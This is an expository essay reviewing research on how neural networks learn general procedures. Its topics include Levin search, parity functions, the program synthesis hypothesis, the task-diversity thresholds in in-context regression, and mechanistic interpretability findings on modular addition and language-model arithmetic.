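The Hanoi program's first three instructions make the instructions in the earlier program more likely to appear, including those that define a procedure and let it call itself. The Hanoi program never calls the earlier program itself. With this help, the probability of generating the whole solution was 9.3 × 10^−11. Without it, the probability of generating just the seven instructions that solve the puzzle was 4.5 × 10^−14. Schmidhuber estimates that the help made the search about a thousand times faster, reducing it from several years to a few days. In the terms of the 40-bit example, practice on strings of ones and twos saved about ten bits.

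This is a clear case of a system discovering a method on one kind of task and finding another method sooner because of it. But Schmidhuber gave the system a lot of help. He chose the practice task in the hope that it would teach recursion, supplied an instruction that moves a disk and two that swap the roles of the pegs, and raised the starting probabilities of several useful instructions. He also calculated that the system could have solved ten disks within an hour, without practice, if its language had contained only the seven instructions in the main part of the solution. Well-chosen instructions would therefore have helped more than the practice did. A badly chosen series of practice tasks can even take more time than it saves.

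Search time also grows exponentially with the amount of new code a task needs. By Schmidhuber's estimate, a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limits of computation, might find an additional 200-bit program in a minute but would still fail to find one of 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters.

### Why gradient descent needs partial progress

In Levin search, a failed program provides no information except that it failed. Gradient descent finds a direction of improvement for every weight in a network, even one with a billion weights, using roughly as much computation as running the network a few times. This takes much less computation than trying programs one by one, provided that a partly correct network makes smaller errors than a wrong one. Text prediction meets this condition well because improvements in spelling, grammar and grasp of the subject each lower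 the error.

*Parity functions* do not meet this condition. A parity function looks at certain positions in a string of bits and outputs 1 if they contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the string has 50 bits and the relevant positions are 3, 17 and 41. A learner that has identified only positions 3 and 17 still guesses right just half the time, the same as if it had identified none, because bit 41 is as likely to reverse the answer as not.

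If the relevant positions can be any subset of the 50, there are 2^50 possible functions, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. The network's squared correlations with all these functions therefore add up to at most 1, whatever it currently computes. They average at most 2^−50, so a typical correlation with the right function is no more than about 2^−25, or one part in 33 million. Random variation among the training examples hides a correlation that small. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) describes an earlier proof that the gradient is essentially the same whichever parity function is the target.

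The problem is easy to solve with ordinary algebra. Each example gives an equation about which positions count, and a computer can solve the equations after slightly more than 50 examples. *Provable limitations of deep learning* also notes that gradient descent might still succeed from a carefully chosen starting network, even if the gradient is nearly constant. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn something from a reasonable number of examples, some network of reasonable size can learn it by stochastic gradient descent, the common version that uses a few examples at a time. But the starting network is specially designed, so a person has to supply much of the method before training begins.

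Ordinary networks can learn parity functions when only a few positions are relevant. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that stochastic gradient descent learns them at close to the computational limit, which is about *n*^*k* steps for *k* relevant positions out of *n*. With 100 positions, that is about a million steps when three are relevant and a trillion when six are.

Intermediate answers make the method much easier to find. Suppose each training example also gives the running result after each of the six relevant positions. The learner can then identify one position at a time from 100 candidates, so it considers at most 600 possibilities. In a comment on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a 2026 essay by Zach Furman, a reader recalled a similar experiment in which a network had to combine the answers to *k* simple questions about images. The network stopped learning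 at around *k* = 4 when trained only on the combined answer, but reached *k* = 20 when given targets for the separate questions.

Eran Malach proved a broader result in 2023, in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*. Even a very simple linear predictor can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, if its training data include suitable intermediate steps. Developers can get a model to produce such steps by rewarding partial progress during reinforcement learning, as the DELTA study did with staged rewards, or by training it on worked solutions. A model may learn a method from worked solutions with little computation, but the people who wrote them had already done the work of finding it.

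### The program synthesis hypothesis

Furman proposes that deep learning, meaning the training of networks with many layers, succeeds because it performs a tractable form of *program synthesis*. On this hypothesis, training finds simple programs that explain the data, much as Solomonoff induction would, but without searching through every possible program. A program here is any solution built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. The most direct evidence is that researchers have found recognisable algorithms inside trained networks, including one for modular addition.

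One piece of indirect evidence is that networks of practical size can recognise photographs. A one-megapixel photograph has about a million inputs, and a network that could approximate every smooth function of them would need an impossibly large number of weights, so the functions that practical networks learn must have some special structure. Furman suggests that this structure is composition, in which edges form shapes and shapes form objects. Theorems support this idea by showing that some functions a deep network can compute step by step require exponentially more weights in a shallow one. But these theorems concern specially constructed functions, and they prove only that a compact solution exists, which training might still fail to find.

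Furman conjectures that, in the space of possible weights, programs with shared pieces lie close together and simple programs lie along downhill paths to complex ones. If so, gradient descent could build a program up in stages and avoid the exponential running time of Levin search, for the same reason that a search can when a program's parts can be tested separately. Furman calls the idea speculative and imprecise.

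In the comments, Furman accepted that training can't be a fast version of Solomonoff induction for every short program. A *pseudorandom function*, for example, is a short program whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks its key. An ideal learner with unlimited time would find such programs, because a large enough network can contain them. But if training could learn them efficiently from their outputs, it could break standard cryptography. At most, training is a fast version of Solomonoff induction for programs with useful intermediate stages, and nobody has worked out which programs those are. Furman also points to research suggesting that what a network learns early affects what it can learn later, which does not happen to an ideal learner that considers every program at once.

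A reader named Artemy objected that every network is a program, and that all networks with the same design have the same length, so the claim must be about simple *functions*. Furman replied that two networks can give identical answers and still respond differently to further training, so the mechanism matters too. Artemy also observed that a network's design and the preparation of its data affect how well it generalises, which is hard to explain by a universal preference for simplicity alone. Another reader, trained in program synthesis, thought the thesis was almost obvious and expected networks to find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest.

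The hypothesis lacks a definition of "program", its central term. A network's behaviour changes smoothly as its weights change, so a gradual path can lead from one program to a different one with no point at which the first becomes the second. Furman hopes to define programs through *degeneracies*, directions in which the weights can change without affecting what the network does. For example, a network with neurons that never activate behaves like a smaller network. Even with a good definition, researchers would have to explain why local improvements so often lead to good overall solutions.

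### Evolution as a cost estimate

The amount of computation evolution used gives a rough estimate of how much another undirected search for general problem solvers might need. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this approach in a 2020 draft report forecasting when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals, from the first ones with neurons to humans, had performed about 10^41 operations. Training GPT-3, the largest language model of that year, had taken about 3 × 10^23. A million chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about three trillion years to match evolution. Cotra treated the evolutionary figure, called the *evolution anchor*, as a high estimate and gave it a weight of 10% in the forecast.

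The figure may be much too high, because natural selection favored survival and reproduction, while engineers can select for problem solving directly. But it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in.

The 10^41 figure is more useful for ruling out blind search. It is about 2^136, so even if each trial took a single operation, that many operations would cover programs of only about 136 bits, or 17 characters. The genome may use as much as 600 million bits to specify the human brain. Evolution could produce something that long only because many of the intermediate stages were working animals. It still had less guidance than gradient descent does, because natural selection acts on how many offspring an animal leaves and does not indicate which gene to change.

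### Searching for a learning algorithm

Some researchers expect developers to repeat evolution's achievement more directly, by setting up an automatic search that designs a learning algorithm from scratch. Clune's AI-generating algorithms are one such proposal. Steven Byrnes argues against this expectation in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay written when GPT-3 was new. He distinguishes an outer algorithm, which searches, from the inner algorithm it produces. In evolution, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is the brain.

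Byrnes argues that automatic search works best for inner algorithms that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write. Image classifiers meet both conditions, since they can process thousands of pictures a second and need a great deal of detail about what trucks and dogs look like. Learning algorithms meet neither, because a single run can take weeks on a supercomputer and they rest on a few simple principles that people can work out. A million tests take about 17 minutes at a thousand a second, but would occupy one supercomputer for about 19,000 years if each took a week.

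Byrnes adds that people designed all the well-known learning algorithms, and that the Wright brothers studied birds but did not use an evolutionary process to design their aeroplane. He does expect automatic search to adjust the settings of algorithms that people have written, though. He prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run.

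Commenters on the essay replied that machine learning differs from aviation because it already depends on huge automatic searches. One of them agreed that progress in getting systems to discover learning algorithms had been slow, but thought this raised the likely compute requirement from about 10^28 operations to 10^33 and did not rule the approach out. Others pointed to GPT-3's in-context learning as a learning procedure that gradient descent had already found. Byrnes doubts that this is the right kind of learning for general intelligence, because it leaves the model's weights fixed, and he expects that building new ideas on other new ideas requires changing the weights. A commenter answered that a model could store what it learns in an external memory.

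GPT-3 also weakens the argument that finding a method takes too long. An outer search is slow if it has to wait weeks for each candidate to finish learning, but a language model takes only seconds to learn from the examples in its input. And gradient descent can improve this ability to learn after every batch of text, without testing complete designs one at a time.

Even if Byrnes is right about learning algorithms, his argument doesn't apply to methods such as splitting a problem into parts. He thinks an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn a chain of reasoning the same way it learns a sequence of actions, without a separate outer search.

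## How varied tasks push a network from memorising to a general rule

Gwern argues that a variety of tasks favours a general procedure over memorised answers. Nobody can check this directly in a model like GPT-3, because nobody knows how many different tasks internet text contains. Researchers have therefore tested the argument on a problem small enough for them to write down both the memorising solution and the general one.

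The problem is *in-context linear regression*, which is like predicting a shop's bills from past receipts. The shop sells eight goods at fixed but hidden prices, and each receipt lists the quantities bought and the total, with a small error in the total. After seeing several receipts, a model has to predict the total on the next one. The hidden prices form a vector of eight weights, *w*, and each vector is a separate task. The researchers choose *M*, the number of different tasks in the training data, and then test the model on tasks that were not in that data. During training, the model sees only inputs and outputs, never the weights or a worked solution.

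### Two solutions that disagree

The memorising solution keeps a list of the *M* training tasks and averages them according to how well each one fits the examples:

*ŵ_mem* = Σ *p_i* *w_i*, with *p_i* proportional to exp(−*E_i* / 2*σ*²).

Here *E_i* is the sum of task *i*'s squared errors on the examples, and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. The shares *p_i* add up to 1.

The general solution is *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that needs no list of earlier tasks:

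*ŵ_ridge* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*.

*X* holds the example inputs, *y* holds their outputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. The term *σ*²*I* pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, which keeps it from fitting the noise too closely. With only one weight, the formula reduces to Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + *σ*²).

Suppose there is one weight, the noise variance is 0.25, and the training data contain two tasks, with weights 1 and −1. A new task has weight 2 and gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). On these examples, the remembered weight 1 has a total squared error of 5, and −1 has an error of 45. The memorising solution therefore gives weight 1 a share e^80 times larger than that of −1, and predicts 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 10/5.25, or about 1.90, and predicts 5.7, which is much closer to the correct answer of 6. More examples from the new task would not correct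 the memorising solution, because they would further increase the share of weight 1.

On a familiar task, however, the memorising solution is more accurate than ridge regression. If the examples are (1, 1) and (2, 2), the memorising solution predicts exactly 3 and ridge regression predicts 2.86. Since training uses only familiar tasks, the memorising solution has the lower training error for any finite *M*, so a network that minimised that error perfectly would never use ridge regression.

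### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that networks use ridge regression anyway when trained on enough tasks. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of 16 examples, with eight weights per task. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the memorising solution and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, and with the most tasks, its error on new ones was close to the best possible.

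The researchers located the change by training longer on the same tasks. Extra training encouraged memorising when *M* was below a certain threshold, but brought the model closer to ridge regression when *M* was above it. This *task-diversity threshold* was between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 to 32,768) for their main model, and about 2^11.5 (2,900) for a smaller one. The main model trained on 128 million sequences, so even at 2^15 tasks it saw each task about 3,900 times and had plenty of opportunity to memorise it.

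Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had memorised the tasks imprecisely, which would make it look more general. They blurred the memorising solution by replacing each memorised task with a small cloud of similar ones, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred solution.

The threshold also doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from roughly 2^14 tasks for 8 weights to 2^15 for 16 and 2^16 for 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the whole space grows much faster, exponentially with the number of weights, so the networks weren't succeeding just because every new task was close to an old one.

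In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) derived a similar transition mathematically for a simplified transformer with most of its nonlinear steps removed. With plentiful data and examples, the gap between the model's errors on new and familiar tasks shrinks steadily as tasks are added, and vanishes once there are as many tasks as weights. The thresholds in the experiments were far higher, partly because a real transformer, unlike the simplified one, can fully represent the memorising solution, so it needs more varied tasks to keep it from memorising.

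### How different the tasks are

Thousands of tasks add little variety if they are nearly identical. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the range of tasks as well as their number. They used task vectors of length 1, which lie on the surface of a sphere, and trained each model only on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed point. An angle of 15° gives a small cap around that point, and 180° gives the whole sphere.

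With ten weights and no noise, models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the centre of the cap. With noise, the transition moved to about 135°. The best possible predictor for the training tasks would have failed outside the cap, because its weight vector would always come from inside the cap.

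In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the models had to extend their rule only to the remaining 6%, a smaller region than the angle suggests. But the transition occurred at about the same angle in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%, so coverage alone doesn't determine where it occurs.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models, varying the cap's angle and the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many similar tasks solved new tasks from the same cap but failed outside it. Only models trained on enough tasks from a wide enough cap did well on the whole sphere, though models trained on narrow caps needed fewer examples to make good predictions within them.

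### Fit against complexity

At intermediate diversities, networks often find the general rule and then abandon it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tracked this in a small transformer. With 16 to 128 tasks, the model first approached ridge regression and later moved to the memorising solution. With 362 or more it stayed at ridge regression until training ended. (In the reverse case, known as *grokking*, a network memorises first and generalises later.)

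Their explanation is that training trades accuracy against complexity, and that the balance shifts as data accumulate. They borrow a formula from Bayesian statistics that scores a solution, after *n* examples, at roughly

*n* × (average error) + *λ* × log *n*,

where *λ* measures the solution's complexity and a lower score is better. Early on, a simple solution can win despite its larger error. But *n* grows much faster than log *n*, so a more accurate solution eventually wins. As *M* rises, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in accuracy shrinks, which postpones the change. Measurements of the trained networks broadly fitted this account, although the formula describes ideal Bayesian learning and nobody has derived it for gradient descent.

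Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar idea into numerical predictions. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two solutions and calculate the log odds of memorising after *N* training steps as

*η* = *γN*^(1−*α*) × Δ*L* − ln 2 × (*K_mem*^*β* − *K_gen*^*β*).

Δ*L* is the amount by which memorising lowers the training error. The researchers estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of the two solutions, *K_mem* and *K_gen*, by compressing the code and data each one needs. *K_mem* grows with *M* because the memorising solution needs the list of tasks. When *η* is zero, the network gives both solutions equal weight. If *α* were one half, doubling the ratio of the complexity term to Δ*L* would quadruple the training time needed to reach that point.

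With only *α*, *β* and *γ* fitted, the equation predicted the outputs of regression networks with an average *R*² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is good evidence that length matters roughly as the argument from compactness requires. But the researchers supplied both candidate solutions, so the equation predicts when a network will favour one over the other but doesn't explain how it found either. They also acknowledge that a solution's compressed size is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a transformer to implement.

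The equation implies that a network will eventually memorise any finite set of tasks, though this can take an extremely long time. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorisation even at high task diversity, in a simpler problem where the model predicts draws from an urn of coloured balls. They take this as evidence against a diversity threshold beyond which more training only improves the general rule. Carroll and colleagues did not settle why their models stopped drifting.

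A network may stop memorising because it runs out of room to store its training tasks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied networks that predict *Markov chains*, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They found two thresholds in the variety of the training data. Below the first, the memorising mechanism develops before the best general one can. Between the two, the general mechanism develops first but memorising later replaces it. Above the second, the network apparently can't store the chains reliably and keeps the general rule indefinitely. This fits the finding of Raventós and colleagues that adding layers to their small model raised its threshold. A larger network may therefore need more varied data before it stops memorising.

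### A general rule as unfinished memorising

These accounts treat the two solutions as rivals, but Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that in regression the general rule is roughly an early version of the memorising one. They analysed *kernel regression*, a method that combines a fixed set of features and learns only how much of each to use. It first learns the average of the training tasks. Next it learns to multiply each example's input by its output and add up the products, the calculation that gave 10 in the one-weight example. With many examples, this is already close to ridge regression. Later it learns the finer corrections that pull its predictions towards the nearest training task.

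Those corrections depend on how far the collection of tasks departs from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A large random collection departs only slightly, so the corrections are small and the network takes a long time to learn them. On this account, the number of tasks matters mainly because it affects how close the collection is to a Gaussian.

Turnbull and Simon tested this with just four tasks, each defined by three weights chosen to point towards a different corner of a regular tetrahedron. A network with fixed features learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly, and after a billion training samples it had not begun to memorise the original four. They also trained transformers on 256 tasks, and with an ordinary random collection the models eventually memorised them. When they adjusted the collection to remove its excess *kurtosis*, a measure of how common extreme values are, the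 models kept using the general rule throughout training.

If this account is right, the general rule is an intermediate stage that gradient descent passes through, so a network can reach it without any comparison between the sizes of two complete programs. The usefulness of that stage would also be a lucky feature of regression. Gibson and colleagues found separate mechanisms for the two solutions in their Markov-chain networks, so the account may not extend to every problem.

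### Why shared structure speeds up learning

Variety can also shorten the search for a solution. When networks learn regression, the error often barely changes for a long time, then drops suddenly. Earlier experiments found that training on several kinds of regression together shortens this plateau. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation based on directions in the space of weights. In their model, training mixes two families of tasks, each of which varies along its own directions and along some that both share.

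The shared directions appear in both families, so they produce twice as strong a training signal and the network learns them first. Learning them increases a weight that scales the whole output, and this in turn speeds up learning along the remaining directions. If *κ* is the fraction of each family's directions that the other shares, the time spent on the plateau, compared with training on a single family that covers all the same directions, is approximately

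(1 + *κ*) / (1 + √*κ*).

The ratio is 1 when the families share nothing or everything. Its lowest value is 0.83, a saving of 17%, when *κ* is about 0.17. In one experiment, each family had eight directions and shared four of them, for which the formula gives a saving of 12%. The derivation uses a simplified transformer and several approximations, but a larger model similar to GPT-2 also learned the shared part first.

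In the same analysis, the simplified network can solve any new task that is a combination of its training directions, even if no training task was close to it. But its error grows as new tasks tilt away from those directions. At an angle *θ*, the error is *q* sin²*θ* + *σ*², where *q* is the number of training directions. With ten directions and no noise (*σ*² = 0), a tilt of 30° gives an error of 2.5. At 90° the error is 10, no better than always answering zero.

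Kwon and colleagues suggest that models appear to generalise to unfamiliar tasks because those tasks are combinations of familiar ones. This can't be the whole explanation for full transformers. Tasks from even a narrow cap of a sphere can be combined to give every direction, yet Goddard and colleagues' models failed on tasks outside the narrow caps they were trained on.

### How far the rule reaches

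Varied data can make a general rule a better compromise between accuracy and complexity than memorising, and a network can find that rule without being shown it. But the researchers chose in advance to make every task a weighted sum of the inputs and to present the examples in a fixed format. They formulated the problem for the network, as people did for the General Problem Solver.

Goddard and colleagues also found the transition beyond weighted sums, in classification and in a small nonlinear problem, where the critical angle was about 60° or 135° depending on how they sampled the tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that training on more tasks also narrows the gap in performance between familiar and new tasks when the output is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum. Developers have used the same approach, with a much wider range of generated tasks, to build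 models that make predictions from tables of data. In all the regression and classification experiments, however, the new tasks came from the family the experimenters had chosen for training.

The rule can also fail under other changes, even within regression. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a different distribution than in training, or when the new task vectors were at right angles to the training ones. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) examined models trained to find the formula behind a set of points. The models accurately fitted points like those in their training data, but often without identifying the true formula, and their ability to recover formulas collapsed on problems outside that range.

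It is also unclear how to apply the thresholds to language models because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, there is no agreed way to divide text into tasks and count them. A page of algebra might be one task or twenty, and a page of chemistry might share some or none of its directions with the algebra. None of these experiments tested whether a network that had learned regression could then solve, or more quickly learn, a different kind of problem.

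## Whether trained networks contain algorithms or rules of thumb

In the regression experiments, researchers knew both candidate solutions and could test a network on tasks where the two gave different answers. This is rarely possible with a language model, because nobody has a list of the procedures it might be using. Correct answers don't identify the procedure either. A program could add two-digit numbers correctly by carrying digits as schoolchildren do, by estimating the sum and working out its last digit separately, or by looking up the answer in a table of all 10,000 possible sums.

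To tell such procedures apart, researchers examine the calculation inside the network. A transformer's main components are *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, and *neurons*, which process the information at each position. For each input, every neuron produces a number called its activation. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, then change them to see how the network's output changes. In *ablation*, they switch a component off, often by setting its output to zero. In *activation patching*, they replace its output with the one it produced for a different input. Suppose a network is calculating 226 − 68. If replacing one component's output with its output for 21 + 17 shifts the answer towards 38, that component affects the answer. The components that matter for a task make up the task's *circuit*.

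### Addition on a circle

The best-understood circuit performs *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping back to 0 after 112. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4.

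The network learned the following procedure:

1. Place both numbers, *a* and *b*, on several circles. On circle *k*, the number *a* is at the angle *w_k a*, where *w_k* = 2π*k*/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. Add the two angles, here called *α* and *β*, with the help of trigonometric identities. The cosine of their sum is cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*, and the sine is sin *α* cos *β* + cos *α* sin *β*, so the network needs only the values it stored in step 1.
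3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w_k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), and add up the scores from all the circles. The answer with the highest total wins.

The wrapping happens automatically because a full turn leads back to the start. On any one circle, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. The network used five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, each of which puts the numbers in a different order. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and the next number up scores about −2.

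Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network's computation. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The formula in step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing those scores with the formula slightly improved its predictions. This is strong evidence that the network had found an exact method that nobody had shown it, which is why Furman relies on this example to argue for program synthesis.

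The network took time to find the method. It soon answered all its training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low and rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Power and colleagues first reported this late jump, called *grokking*, in 2022.

The network learned the circular method gradually, although grokking looks sudden. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network did when it could use only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. After an initial period of memorisation, the circular method grew steadily stronger while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as *weight decay*, a common part of training that shrinks every weight a little at each step, removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network did not grok. Gradient descent could find the circular method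 because a weak version of it was already useful.

Other networks have learned the same method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer learns modular multiplication by turning it into addition. If numbers wrap around at 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar trigonometry in an image generator that added numbers shown as pictures. But each network learned the method from scratch, so these results don't show transfer, which would require a single network to learn the method on one task and use it on another.

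### Different algorithms for the same data

Training does not always lead to this method, even for addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call it the *Clock* algorithm and describe another, the *Pizza* algorithm, which also places the two numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Every pair that adds up to 4 on the clock has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the network can work out the sum from which line the midpoint is on.

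The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because every such pair has the same midpoint. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Pizza's score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(*w_k*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which falls to zero for opposite numbers. The network compensates by combining several circles. In one example, it was right 33% of the time with one circle, 91% with three and 100% with all six.

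Zhong and colleagues could change which algorithm a network learned by changing how much it relied on attention. The Clock algorithm has to multiply values, which attention does easily, while the Pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, which suit ordinary neurons. Networks that relied heavily on attention learned the Clock, and the rest tended to learn the Pizza. Wider networks had to rely more on attention before they switched to the Clock. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy. Only about a third of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms to future work.

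These results complicate the argument that training finds the most compact general method. The most compact method depends on which operations a network performs easily, so a small change in design can change the method it learns. All the networks learned to add, though, so the general ability was more predictable than the algorithm they used.

### From short sequences to very long ones

A network can also learn a procedure that works far beyond the range of its training data. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied *streaming parity*, in which a network reads a sequence of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is odd or even. They used a *recurrent network*, which reads one symbol at a time and updates its internal state, a set of activations. After training on every sequence of up to ten symbols, the network solved sequences of 10,000.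 Every symbol counts in this task, so the network doesn't have to discover which positions matter, as it would for the parity functions that gradient descent fails to learn.

The ideal solution is a machine with two states, "odd" and "even", that switches whenever it reads a one. The network began by giving every training sequence its own internal state, in effect memorising them all. Once it had fitted the training data, states began to merge. Eventually every new symbol led to a state the network already had, and from then on it could handle sequences of any length. The final machine still had many more than two states, but the extra ones were redundant.

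Training did not reward the network for handling long sequences, so van Rossem and Saxe had to explain why its internal states merge. Suppose two sequences require the same outputs for all later symbols, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Similar internal states produce similar outputs, so moving the other sequence's state towards the correct one improves its prediction. Gradient descent can therefore bring the two states together. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged required the same outputs for all later symbols.

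Merging requires enough training data and small enough starting weights. Networks that did not meet these conditions still fitted their training data but did no better than chance on sequences of 100 symbols, and the boundary between success and failure was sharp. The theory also fits recurrent networks better than transformers, which do not fully generalise to parity sequences of arbitrary length. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe saw similar merging only in the attention patterns.

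### Arithmetic in language models

All of these networks trained on a single task. A language model also trains on a great deal of arithmetic, but mixed in with trillions of tokens of other text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four such models add, subtract, multiply and divide, and found what they call a *bag of heuristics*. They focused on Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. For 226 − 68, one of its neurons raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the score of 158 only slightly, but their combined effect is usually enough for the model to answer correctly.

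About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers performed most of the computation, and Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of them to a recognisable rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model made mistakes because its rules supported the correct answer less strongly, not because too few rules applied, since slightly more applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right.

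Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether a model used some other method earlier in training. They studied Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from throughout training. The rules were the main mechanism from the first copy that was good at arithmetic onward. The rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that an exact algorithm replaced them, as happens in grokking.

This is good evidence that broad training can produce a patchwork of rules of thumb even when a short exact method exists. But the models had to give each answer in a single step, and they represented numbers up to about 1,000 as single tokens. Schoolbook addition works digit by digit, so it was hard for them to use. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read each digit separately might work differently.

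A few rules of thumb can also add up to an exact procedure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, produced an estimate near 92. Another set produced the sum's last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's explanation, like its score, is therefore not a reliable guide to the method it used.

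The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that did not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. In a list of references, it helped predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which depends on when the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature does the addition.

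This is a clear case of a model reusing one component in very different contexts. Lindsey and colleagues found similar reuse across languages. When they replaced the "antonym" features in French and Chinese prompts with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the prompt's language. But they report that their tools gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody knows how typical these cases are. Adding two digits is also a much narrower skill than deciding how to approach a problem.

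The researchers found something closer to a general method when the model wrote poetry. Before it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model often had features active for possible final words, such as "rabbit", and it then wrote the line to end with one of them. When the researchers inserted a different target word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. Working backwards from a goal is useful in many fields, but these features represented particular words, so we can't tell from them whether the model uses the same components to plan a proof.

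### Whether different fields share components

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked directly for neurons shared by tasks in different domains. They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they picked out the 0.1% of neurons that seemed to contribute most to correct answers. Two tasks in the same domain shared an average of 12.9% of the neurons picked out for either one, compared with 3.0% for two tasks in different domains.

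They then disrupted the neurons important for one task while the model worked on another, by giving those neurons the activations they would have had for a slightly different problem with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain (points) | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains (points) |
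|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning covered arithmetic, logic and computer code, and these different types of task also shared neurons. The results offer some support for transfer between mathematics and programming, but little for a single reasoning mechanism that also handles physical and social problems.

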